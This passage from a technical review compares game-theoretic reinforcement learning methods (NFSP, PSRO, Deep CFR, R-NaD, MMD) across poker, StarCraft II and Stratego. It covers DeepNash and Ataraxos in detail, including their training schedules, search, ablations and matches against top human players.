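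A comparison on other games suggests that R-NaD may be closer to MMD than it looked. Holeček and Lisý tested both algorithms, and versions of them that learn from a model of the game, on 13-card Goofspiel and Battleship. They trained ten attackers against each policy. At the second of three checkpoints in Battleship, whether MMD or the model-based R-NaD ranked higher depended on whether the score was the worst or the average result against the ten attackers, and the difference was well within the margin of error.

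The most useful missing experiment is a run of the VR-Deep variants on the five games, which would not take enormous resources. With the settings of Xu and colleagues, each iteration plays 10,000 games per player, so 10 million steps would allow about 50 iterations. VR-DeepDCFR+ would process roughly 1.2 billion training samples over those iterations, about 30 times as many as PPO. But Xu and colleagues used ten times as many iterations, so the method might need a larger budget to perform at its best.

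Deep CFR with external sampling would be harder to include. It is not model-free, so it falls outside the hypothesis, and it would use up a fixed number of steps quickly. On the nine-cell boards, trying every action over a player's first four turns creates about 9 × 8 × 7 × 6 = 3,024 lines of play. Ten million steps would allow about 3,000 passes through the game, fewer than a third of the number Brown and colleagues used in a single iteration on flop hold'em. A fair test would have to limit computing time instead of steps.

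Neither Rudolph and colleagues nor Fan and Farina ran DREAM or any improved version of PSRO. Global PSRO would be a natural addition, but Zhang and colleagues ran it on 13-card Goofspiel for about 15 times as many steps as the five-game comparison allows.

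## Evidence from full-size games

Exact exploitability is infeasible to compute for most games that people play competitively, so the evidence for those games comes from matches. A match tests the learning rule together with the network, the simulator, the amount of training and any search during play. The table lists the best-known programs for three large games.

| Game | Program | Main method | Search during play |
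|---|---|---|---|
| No-limit hold'em | DeepStack, Libratus, ReBeL | CFR | Yes |
| StarCraft II | AlphaStar | Imitation of human games, then a league of competing policies | No |
| Stratego | DeepNash | R-NaD | No |
| Stratego | Ataraxos | A mixture of PPO and MMD | Yes |

None of these is a plain version of NFSP, PSRO or Deep CFR, although the poker programs use CFR and AlphaStar's league resembles PSRO.

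### Poker: CFR with search

DeepStack (2017), Libratus (2017) and ReBeL (2020) all run CFR during the hand. Libratus starts from a policy that Monte Carlo CFR computed in advance for a simplified game, then solves the rest of each hand in more detail as it plays. DeepStack solves a few moves ahead before each decision and uses neural networks to estimate the value of what comes later. ReBeL uses no simplified game and learns its value network through self-play. All three keep the table of regrets that Deep CFR replaces with a network, because the part of the game they solve at any moment is small enough for a table.

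Neither player knows the other's cards, so the rest of a poker hand has no single starting position. The program needs a probability for each set of private cards that each player might hold, given the betting so far. Hold'em has 1,326 possible sets, so 2,652 numbers describe the situation. The two players' cards can combine in about 1.6 million ways, and CFR can cover all of them in every iteration.

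In Stratego, the same list would need more than 10³³ entries per player at the start of the game. Battles reveal pieces and shorten the list, but ten hidden pieces of different types can still be arranged in 10!, or about 3.6 million, ways. The program cannot simply drop most of these arrangements, because the right play with one depends on the play with the others, as with winning and losing cards in the bluffing game.

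Search with hidden information also needs a safeguard. Kubicek and colleagues show why with a version of matching pennies in which a match is worth 1 on heads and 2 on tails, and both players choose heads two times in three at equilibrium. Suppose player 2 chooses secretly, and player 1 then searches for a reply, assuming that player 2 followed the equilibrium policy. Heads and tails have the same expected value for player 1 (2/3 × 1 = 1/3 × 2 = 2/3), so the search may settle on tails every time. An opponent who knows this can always choose heads, and player 1 then wins nothing.

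Poker programs can prevent this with a "gadget game", which gives the opponent an imaginary extra decision in each hidden situation. The opponent can play on, or stop and accept what that situation was worth against the program's old policy. In the example, player 2 loses 2/3 by stopping, whether it chose heads or tails. If player 1 always chose tails, player 2 would play on after choosing heads, losing nothing, and stop after choosing tails. Player 1's best strategy in the gadget game is to choose heads exactly two times in three. In general, an exact solution of the gadget game is no more exploitable than the old policy.

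### NFSP against a small ReBeL

In 2026, Reddi and colleagues compared NFSP with ReBeL in two-player hold'em. They trained PPO-NFSP, PQN-NFSP and ReBeL on 10 million samples each, with ten random seeds, and played them against a ReBeL program trained on 5 million. Both forms of NFSP usually failed to break even against it, despite having twice as much training data. The ReBeL programs trained on 10 million samples did well against it.

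The test favours ReBeL, because its search uses the rules of the game and the opponent was another copy of the same method. But all the programs used small networks, with two layers of 128 units, and ReBeL ran only two CFR iterations for each part of the game it solved, which leaves CFR far from a solution. The result is therefore weak evidence about either method at full strength. Reddi and colleagues also left plain PPO out of the hold'em test, so it does not show whether NFSP's averaging helped there.

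That study ran Deep CFR only on Kuhn and Leduc poker. The best evidence on Deep CFR in a full-size game is still its 2019 matches in limit hold'em, where it beat NFSP and lost narrowly to agents built from the larger abstractions of the game.

For six other games, the reference opponent was PPO-NFSP with half the training. The two forms of NFSP had a clear advantage over it in five-card draw, seven-card stud and Werewolf, but struggled in Goofspiel and failed to break even in Bluff and Kemps. Many games of Bluff and Kemps ran out of time and ended in draws, which lowered the win rates. These matches mostly measure how much a second 5 million samples help NFSP, since the opponent was also trained with NFSP.

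Policy gradients have produced respectable play in no-limit hold'em. Fan and Farina's program beat Slumbot, though by a much smaller margin than GTO Wizard AI did.

### StarCraft II: a league of opponents

In StarCraft II, two players gather resources and build armies in real time, and each sees only part of the map. DeepMind's AlphaStar (2019) defeated professional players. As *AI in Human-computer Gaming* (2021) describes, it trained one agent for each of the game's three races. The agents first learned to imitate human games, then improved by reinforcement learning in a league with three roles:

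| Role | Opponents | Resets |
|---|---|---|
| Main agent | Itself and all policies in the league | Never |
| Main exploiter | Current and earlier main agents | Regularly, to the policy learned from human games |
| League exploiter | All policies in the league | Regularly, to the policy learned from human games |

The league keeps frozen copies of all three kinds of agent. The main exploiter looks for weaknesses in the main agent, which then has to fix them. The league exploiter looks for weaknesses in the whole league. The main agent plays the final matches.

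The league uses prioritised fictitious self-play, which favours opponents that often beat the agent. In a simple version, the chance of meeting an opponent is proportional to how often the agent loses to it. An agent that loses to its three opponents 10%, 50% and 80% of the time would play them in 7%, 36% and 57% of its games, respectively.

*An Empirical Study on Google Research Football Multi-agent Scenarios* (2023) points out that league training is similar to PSRO. The exploiters act as oracles, and the league is the population. However, the main agent is a single network that keeps improving, whereas the original PSRO trains a new network at every iteration. The main agent also tries to beat every policy in the league, while PSRO's oracle responds to a meta-solver's mixture, which may leave out most of the population.

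Double oracle's guarantee no longer holds when opponents are chosen by win rate. Suppose the league contains rock, paper and scissors, and the agent always plays rock. It loses only to paper, so it trains against paper and learns scissors. Scissors loses only to rock, so the agent next learns paper, and so on in a circle. An equilibrium meta-solver would mix the three opponents equally and stop. In practice the agent learns gradually and can randomise, so the cycling may be much weaker than in this example.

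The league's computing requirements are a further obstacle. *TStarBot-X* (2020), an attempt to reproduce AlphaStar's methods with fewer resources, found that giving the exploiters the same number of training steps would take more than ten days for a single period. Prioritised fictitious self-play alone was enough for the agent to keep beating its own past versions. The exploiters also depend on human data. They can become competitive within one period because each reset returns them to a policy, learned from that data, that already plays reasonably well.

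AlphaStar is good evidence that training against a population of opponents can work in a very large game. It is weaker evidence for PSRO, because AlphaStar differs from the original algorithm in its use of human games, its continuously trained main agent and its choice of opponents.

### DeepNash: Stratego without search

Perolat and colleagues (*Science*, December 2022) estimate that Stratego's game tree has about 10⁵³⁵ positions, 10¹⁷⁵ times as many as Go's. DeepMind (2022) judged that tree search would not scale to the game, so DeepNash learned from self-play with R-NaD, using no human games, and chose its moves without search.

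In April 2022, DeepNash won 42 of 50 counted games on Gravon, an online Stratego site, and reached an all-time top-three ranking there. Sokota and colleagues, who built the rival program Ataraxos, argue that these opponents were much weaker than the best players. Most strong players had moved to other sites by then, and only 25 players appear in Gravon's final ranking for 2022. The opponents also did not know they were facing a program with a fixed policy, so they had no reason to look for a weakness they could exploit repeatedly.

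A later demonstration at the 2023 Stratego World Championship supports the criticism. DeepNash was strong but not superhuman. It won 19 games and lost 9, including losses to most of the highest-ranked players who tried it.

### How Ataraxos trains

Sokota and colleagues first posted their work on Ataraxos in 2025. It appeared in *Nature* on September 30, 2026, according to the MIT News article *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego* (Zewe, 2026).

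Ataraxos trains two networks together by self-play. The setup network places the 40 pieces one at a time, and the move network then plays the game. The outcome of each game updates both. Sixteen H100 graphics processors each run 1,536 games in parallel, so every training iteration produces about 5 million positions. After roughly 42,000 iterations, the program had played 163 million games.

The move network maximises an objective with three parts, each a version of a term described earlier for PPO or MMD:

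- PPO's payoff term gives no extra credit once a probability has changed by more than 20%.
- A KL penalty with a constant strength of 0.1 keeps the new policy close to the one that played the games.
- A second KL penalty, with strength α, pulls the policy towards a magnet.

The magnet picks a movable piece at random and then one of its legal moves. Choosing uniformly among all legal moves would favour Scouts, which often have more moves than other pieces because they can move any distance.

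The central idea is to reduce α and the size of the updates together. Sokota and colleagues lower α in proportion to n^(−0.3), where n is the iteration number, and lower the learning rate on a separate schedule. Their formulas give these values for the move network:

| Iteration | Strength of the magnet, α | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.0001 |
| 1,000 | 0.0063 | 0.0001 |
| 10,000 | 0.0032 | 0.00002 |
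| 42,000 | 0.002 | 0.000005 |

Suppose two moves are equally likely under the magnet, and one is worth 0.01 less than the other, where a win is worth 1 and a loss −1. At a regularised equilibrium with α = 0.05, the policy plays the worse move 82% as often as the better one. With α = 0.002, it plays it 0.7% as often. Regularisation is therefore strong early in training, to prevent cycling, and weak at the end, so that the policy rarely chooses slightly worse moves. As the rock-paper-scissors calculation showed, weaker regularisation also requires smaller steps.

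The program remained weak when the schedule lowered α too slowly. If α fell too fast, the program improved quickly at first, but its play lost its randomness, which left it little ability to learn and often made it easy to exploit.

Ataraxos plays using a slowly moving average of its network's weights, rather than an average of its past policies. In three training runs, the averaged weights did at least as well as the latest ones, and their results varied less between runs. EMAgnet's averaged weights had a similar advantage in much smaller games.

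Another change was to train only on moves whose estimated advantage is in the largest quarter by size and at least 0.01. This made each iteration about 2.5 times as fast and let the program learn more from each game. Sokota and colleagues cannot explain the second effect.

### Search as one more training step

Ataraxos uses a third network, the belief network, to sample the opponent's possible arrangements instead of listing them. This network trains after self-play ends, on games between the finished policies. It receives what one player knows and predicts the types of the opponent's hidden pieces one at a time, taking earlier predictions into account, so it can generate complete arrangements with roughly the right probabilities.

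Before each move, the search does the following:

1. It draws about 1,000 divided by the number of legal moves arrangements from the belief network. With 20 legal moves, that is 50 arrangements.
2. It tries every legal move in each of these arrangements and lets the move network play both sides for another 39 moves.
3. It averages the network's value estimates at the end of these lines to get a value q(a) for each move a.
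4. It applies one MMD update to the policy for the current position and draws a move from the result.

The updated policy is

π(a) proportional to [ exp(q(a)) × ρ(a)^0.002 × π₀(a)^0.02 ]^(1/0.022)

where ρ is the magnet and π₀ is the move network's policy. If the search values one move 0.02 higher than another, which is one percentage point in the chance of winning, it multiplies the odds of choosing that move by about 2.5. The update can be much larger than one in training because it changes the policy at only one position and uses better estimates.

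This avoids the main computational burden of the poker programs' search, which solves a whole subgame for every hidden hand. Stopping the search after one update also limits the benefit. Kubicek and colleagues replace the single update with many, and train a temporary copy of the network during play. In Battleship, a program with this extra training won over 80% of its games against one without it. In small games the extra training substantially improved weak policies, but sampling noise made strong ones very slightly worse.

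A different form of search also works in games with large amounts of hidden information. *General Search Techniques Without Common Knowledge for Imperfect-Information Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2026) presents Obscuro, the first superhuman program for dark chess. Its tests included games against the world's best human players. These results weaken the old assumption that search is suited only to games with as few hidden possibilities as poker.

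### Matches against the best Stratego players

Pim Niemeijer has won four world championships and has spent more than 600 weeks as the top-ranked player. Ataraxos played Niemeijer 20 times over three weeks and won 15 games, lost 1 and drew 4, a score of 85% if draws count as half a win.

Sokota and colleagues told Niemeijer that Ataraxos would not adapt, so it was safe to look for a weakness and keep exploiting it. They paid Niemeijer $1,000 for taking part, plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. Vincent de Boer, a three-time world champion who also worked on DeepNash, thought Ataraxos was at a large disadvantage because only Niemeijer could adapt. The Ataraxos website has an archive of all 20 games.

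If two equally strong players played 16 games without a draw, the chance of a given player winning at least 15 would be about 0.026%. Niemeijer changed approach during the series, so the games were not independent and this figure is only a guide, but luck is an unlikely explanation for so large a margin. The series is also a rough test of exploitability, because one very strong human looked for a weakness and did not find one. Sokota and colleagues do not report a trained best response, which could search for weaknesses over millions of games.

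At the 2025 World Championship, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 demonstration games and lost 2. Players there and in other games found its pieces hard to read. It avoided some bluffs that people like and used others that they consider too risky.

Sokota and colleagues trained a separate program for Barrage Stratego, the eight-piece version on which Pipeline PSRO had set the standard in 2020. Its policy network trained on four H100s for 12 days. Three series began before the belief network was ready, so the move network played them without search:

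| Opponent (world ranking) | Search | Wins | Losses | Draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axel Hangg (4) | No | 29 | 17 | 4 |
| Sébastien Crot (3) | No | 36 | 12 | 2 |
| Pim Niemeijer (1) | No | 26 | 21 | 3 |
| Pim Niemeijer (1) | Yes | 31 | 14 | 5 |

Without search, the network won all three of its series. Its lead over Niemeijer was small, but its combined record of 91 wins and 50 losses is convincing. Self-play learning was therefore enough to beat top human players in Barrage.

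The same approach set new records in all two- to five-player versions of the cooperative card game Hanabi. With search, it beat PerfectDou at dou dizhu by 0.199 ± 0.015 points per deal, a wider margin than its network achieved without search.

### Ataraxos and DeepNash

Both Stratego programs use regularised self-play, but they differ in almost every other respect:

| | DeepNash | Ataraxos |
|---|---|---|
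| Regularisation | The reference policy moves in steps | The magnet stays fixed and its strength falls |
| Training hardware | 1,024 TPU nodes for two to three months | 16 H100s for a week, plus 4 for four days |
| Estimated cost at 2025 prices | $3 million to $4.5 million | Under $8,000 |
| Self-play games | 5.5 billion | 163 million |
| Training examples | 5 to 10 trillion | About 50 billion |
| World Championship demonstrations | 19 wins, 9 losses (2023) | 38 wins, 2 losses (2025) |

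Sokota and colleagues estimate that the reinforcement learning for Ataraxos had about 1/500 of DeepNash's compute cost. Their estimate for DeepNash relies partly on one of its developers' memory of the training time. Ataraxos also needed only a thirtieth as many games, which is a more informative comparison because a faster processor or simulator cannot explain the difference.

The two programs have never played each other. Sokota and colleagues proposed a match and offered to build whatever the match required, but DeepMind replied that DeepNash's code no longer works.

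The championship demonstrations are the closest thing to a common test. If the two programs were equally strong and faced similar opponents, the chance of a gap as large as the one between 19–9 and 38–2 would be less than 1%. This is not a controlled comparison, because the players who volunteered may have differed between the two years. But DeepNash also lost to Niemeijer in 2023, which likewise suggests that it was the weaker program.

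### What the ablations separate

Sokota and colleagues tested the search by changing one part at a time and playing each version against a fixed reference opponent. A 100-point Elo difference corresponds to a score of about 64%.

| Version | Elo | Seconds per move |
|---|---|---|
| Move network without search | 2,095 | 0.004 |
| Full search, as used against Niemeijer | 2,218 | 1.26 |
| Ten moves deep instead of 40 | 2,189 | 0.46 |
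| 200 simulated lines instead of 1,000 | 2,189 | 0.50 |
| No pull towards the magnet | 2,174 | 1.26 |
| Hidden pieces guessed as if the opponent played at random | 2,148 | 1.07 |
| No pull towards the move network | 1,733 | 1.26 |

Search adds 123 points, which would give the full program a score of about 67% against its own network playing without search. Without its learned beliefs, the program loses more than half of that gain, although the margins of error for the two versions overlap slightly. It keeps most of the gain with a fifth of the simulated lines.

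The last row shows that search without the pull towards the original policy makes the program far weaker than no search at all. The simulated opponent is always the program's own move network, so an unrestrained search learns to exploit quirks of that network that real opponents do not share. The matching-pennies example is a simpler case of the same problem.

The results in Barrage agree with the Elo figures but are much noisier. The program scored 55% against Niemeijer without search and 67% with it, but with only 50 games in each series, the difference could easily be luck. Niemeijer had also learned something about the program's setups by the second series, which put the version with search at a disadvantage.

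The training tests isolate the effects of individual parts less clearly. Sokota and colleagues removed learning-rate annealing, α annealing and move filtering one at a time, with three random seeds each. Each removal materially affected performance. The team did not retune the other settings after each removal, so the tests may exaggerate how much each part would matter in a program designed without it. In single-seed tests, a version without distributed training ended up much weaker, and replacing its learned setups with random ones weakened it further.

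No test replaced the learning rule. Training with R-NaD, or with PPO and an ordinary entropy bonus, on the same simulator and network would have shown how much the coordinated schedule adds. The network's input is another possible cause of the gap with DeepNash. Ataraxos learned without human games, but its input has 487 layers of board information, including hand-designed features such as whether a piece has ever threatened, fled from or protected another.

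### NFSP, PSRO and Deep CFR at this scale

The Stratego results strongly support regularised self-play. Two groups with different algorithms got further with it than anyone had with other methods, and one of their programs beat the best human player. These results are not fully independent of the five-game comparison, because Samuel Sokota and Gabriele Farina worked on both that study and Ataraxos, though DeepNash came from a separate group.

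Nobody has reported training NFSP, PSRO or Deep CFR on Stratego at this scale, so the results do not show that they would have failed with the same resources. Pipeline PSRO trained on 820,000 games of Barrage, about 1/200 of the number that Ataraxos played in the full game. Pipeline PSRO's success against older programs is also weak evidence of strength, because Ataraxos won at least 97 of 100 games of Stratego against each of five such programs, including the four that Pipeline PSRO had faced in Barrage. Sokota and colleagues now consider these opponents useful only as a sanity check.

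The length of the games rules out the original Deep CFR. An average self-play game of Ataraxos lasted about 1,300 moves, or 640 decisions per player. Even with two options at each decision, external sampling would have to follow 2⁶⁴⁰ branches, or more than 10¹⁹². Outcome sampling plays one game at a time, but its importance weights would reach the same size. ARMAC and ESCHER avoid these weights, so they would be the natural neural forms of CFR to try. The largest games in their original experiments were, respectively, no-limit hold'em with four betting options and dark chess.

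NFSP could run on Stratego, but its memory would hold only a small fraction of the training decisions. In a run with as many moves as Ataraxos's, each player would make about 10 billion decisions while following its best response. The 30-million-record reservoir that Heinrich and Silver used for limit hold'em would hold 0.3% of them. The sample would still be uniform, but the average-policy network would have to learn a very large game from it.

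PSRO would be the easiest of the three to test. If every oracle needed a complete training run like that of Ataraxos, at about $7,000, ten policies for each player would cost around $140,000, less than a twentieth of the estimate for DeepNash. An oracle that starts from an earlier policy would probably need much less training.
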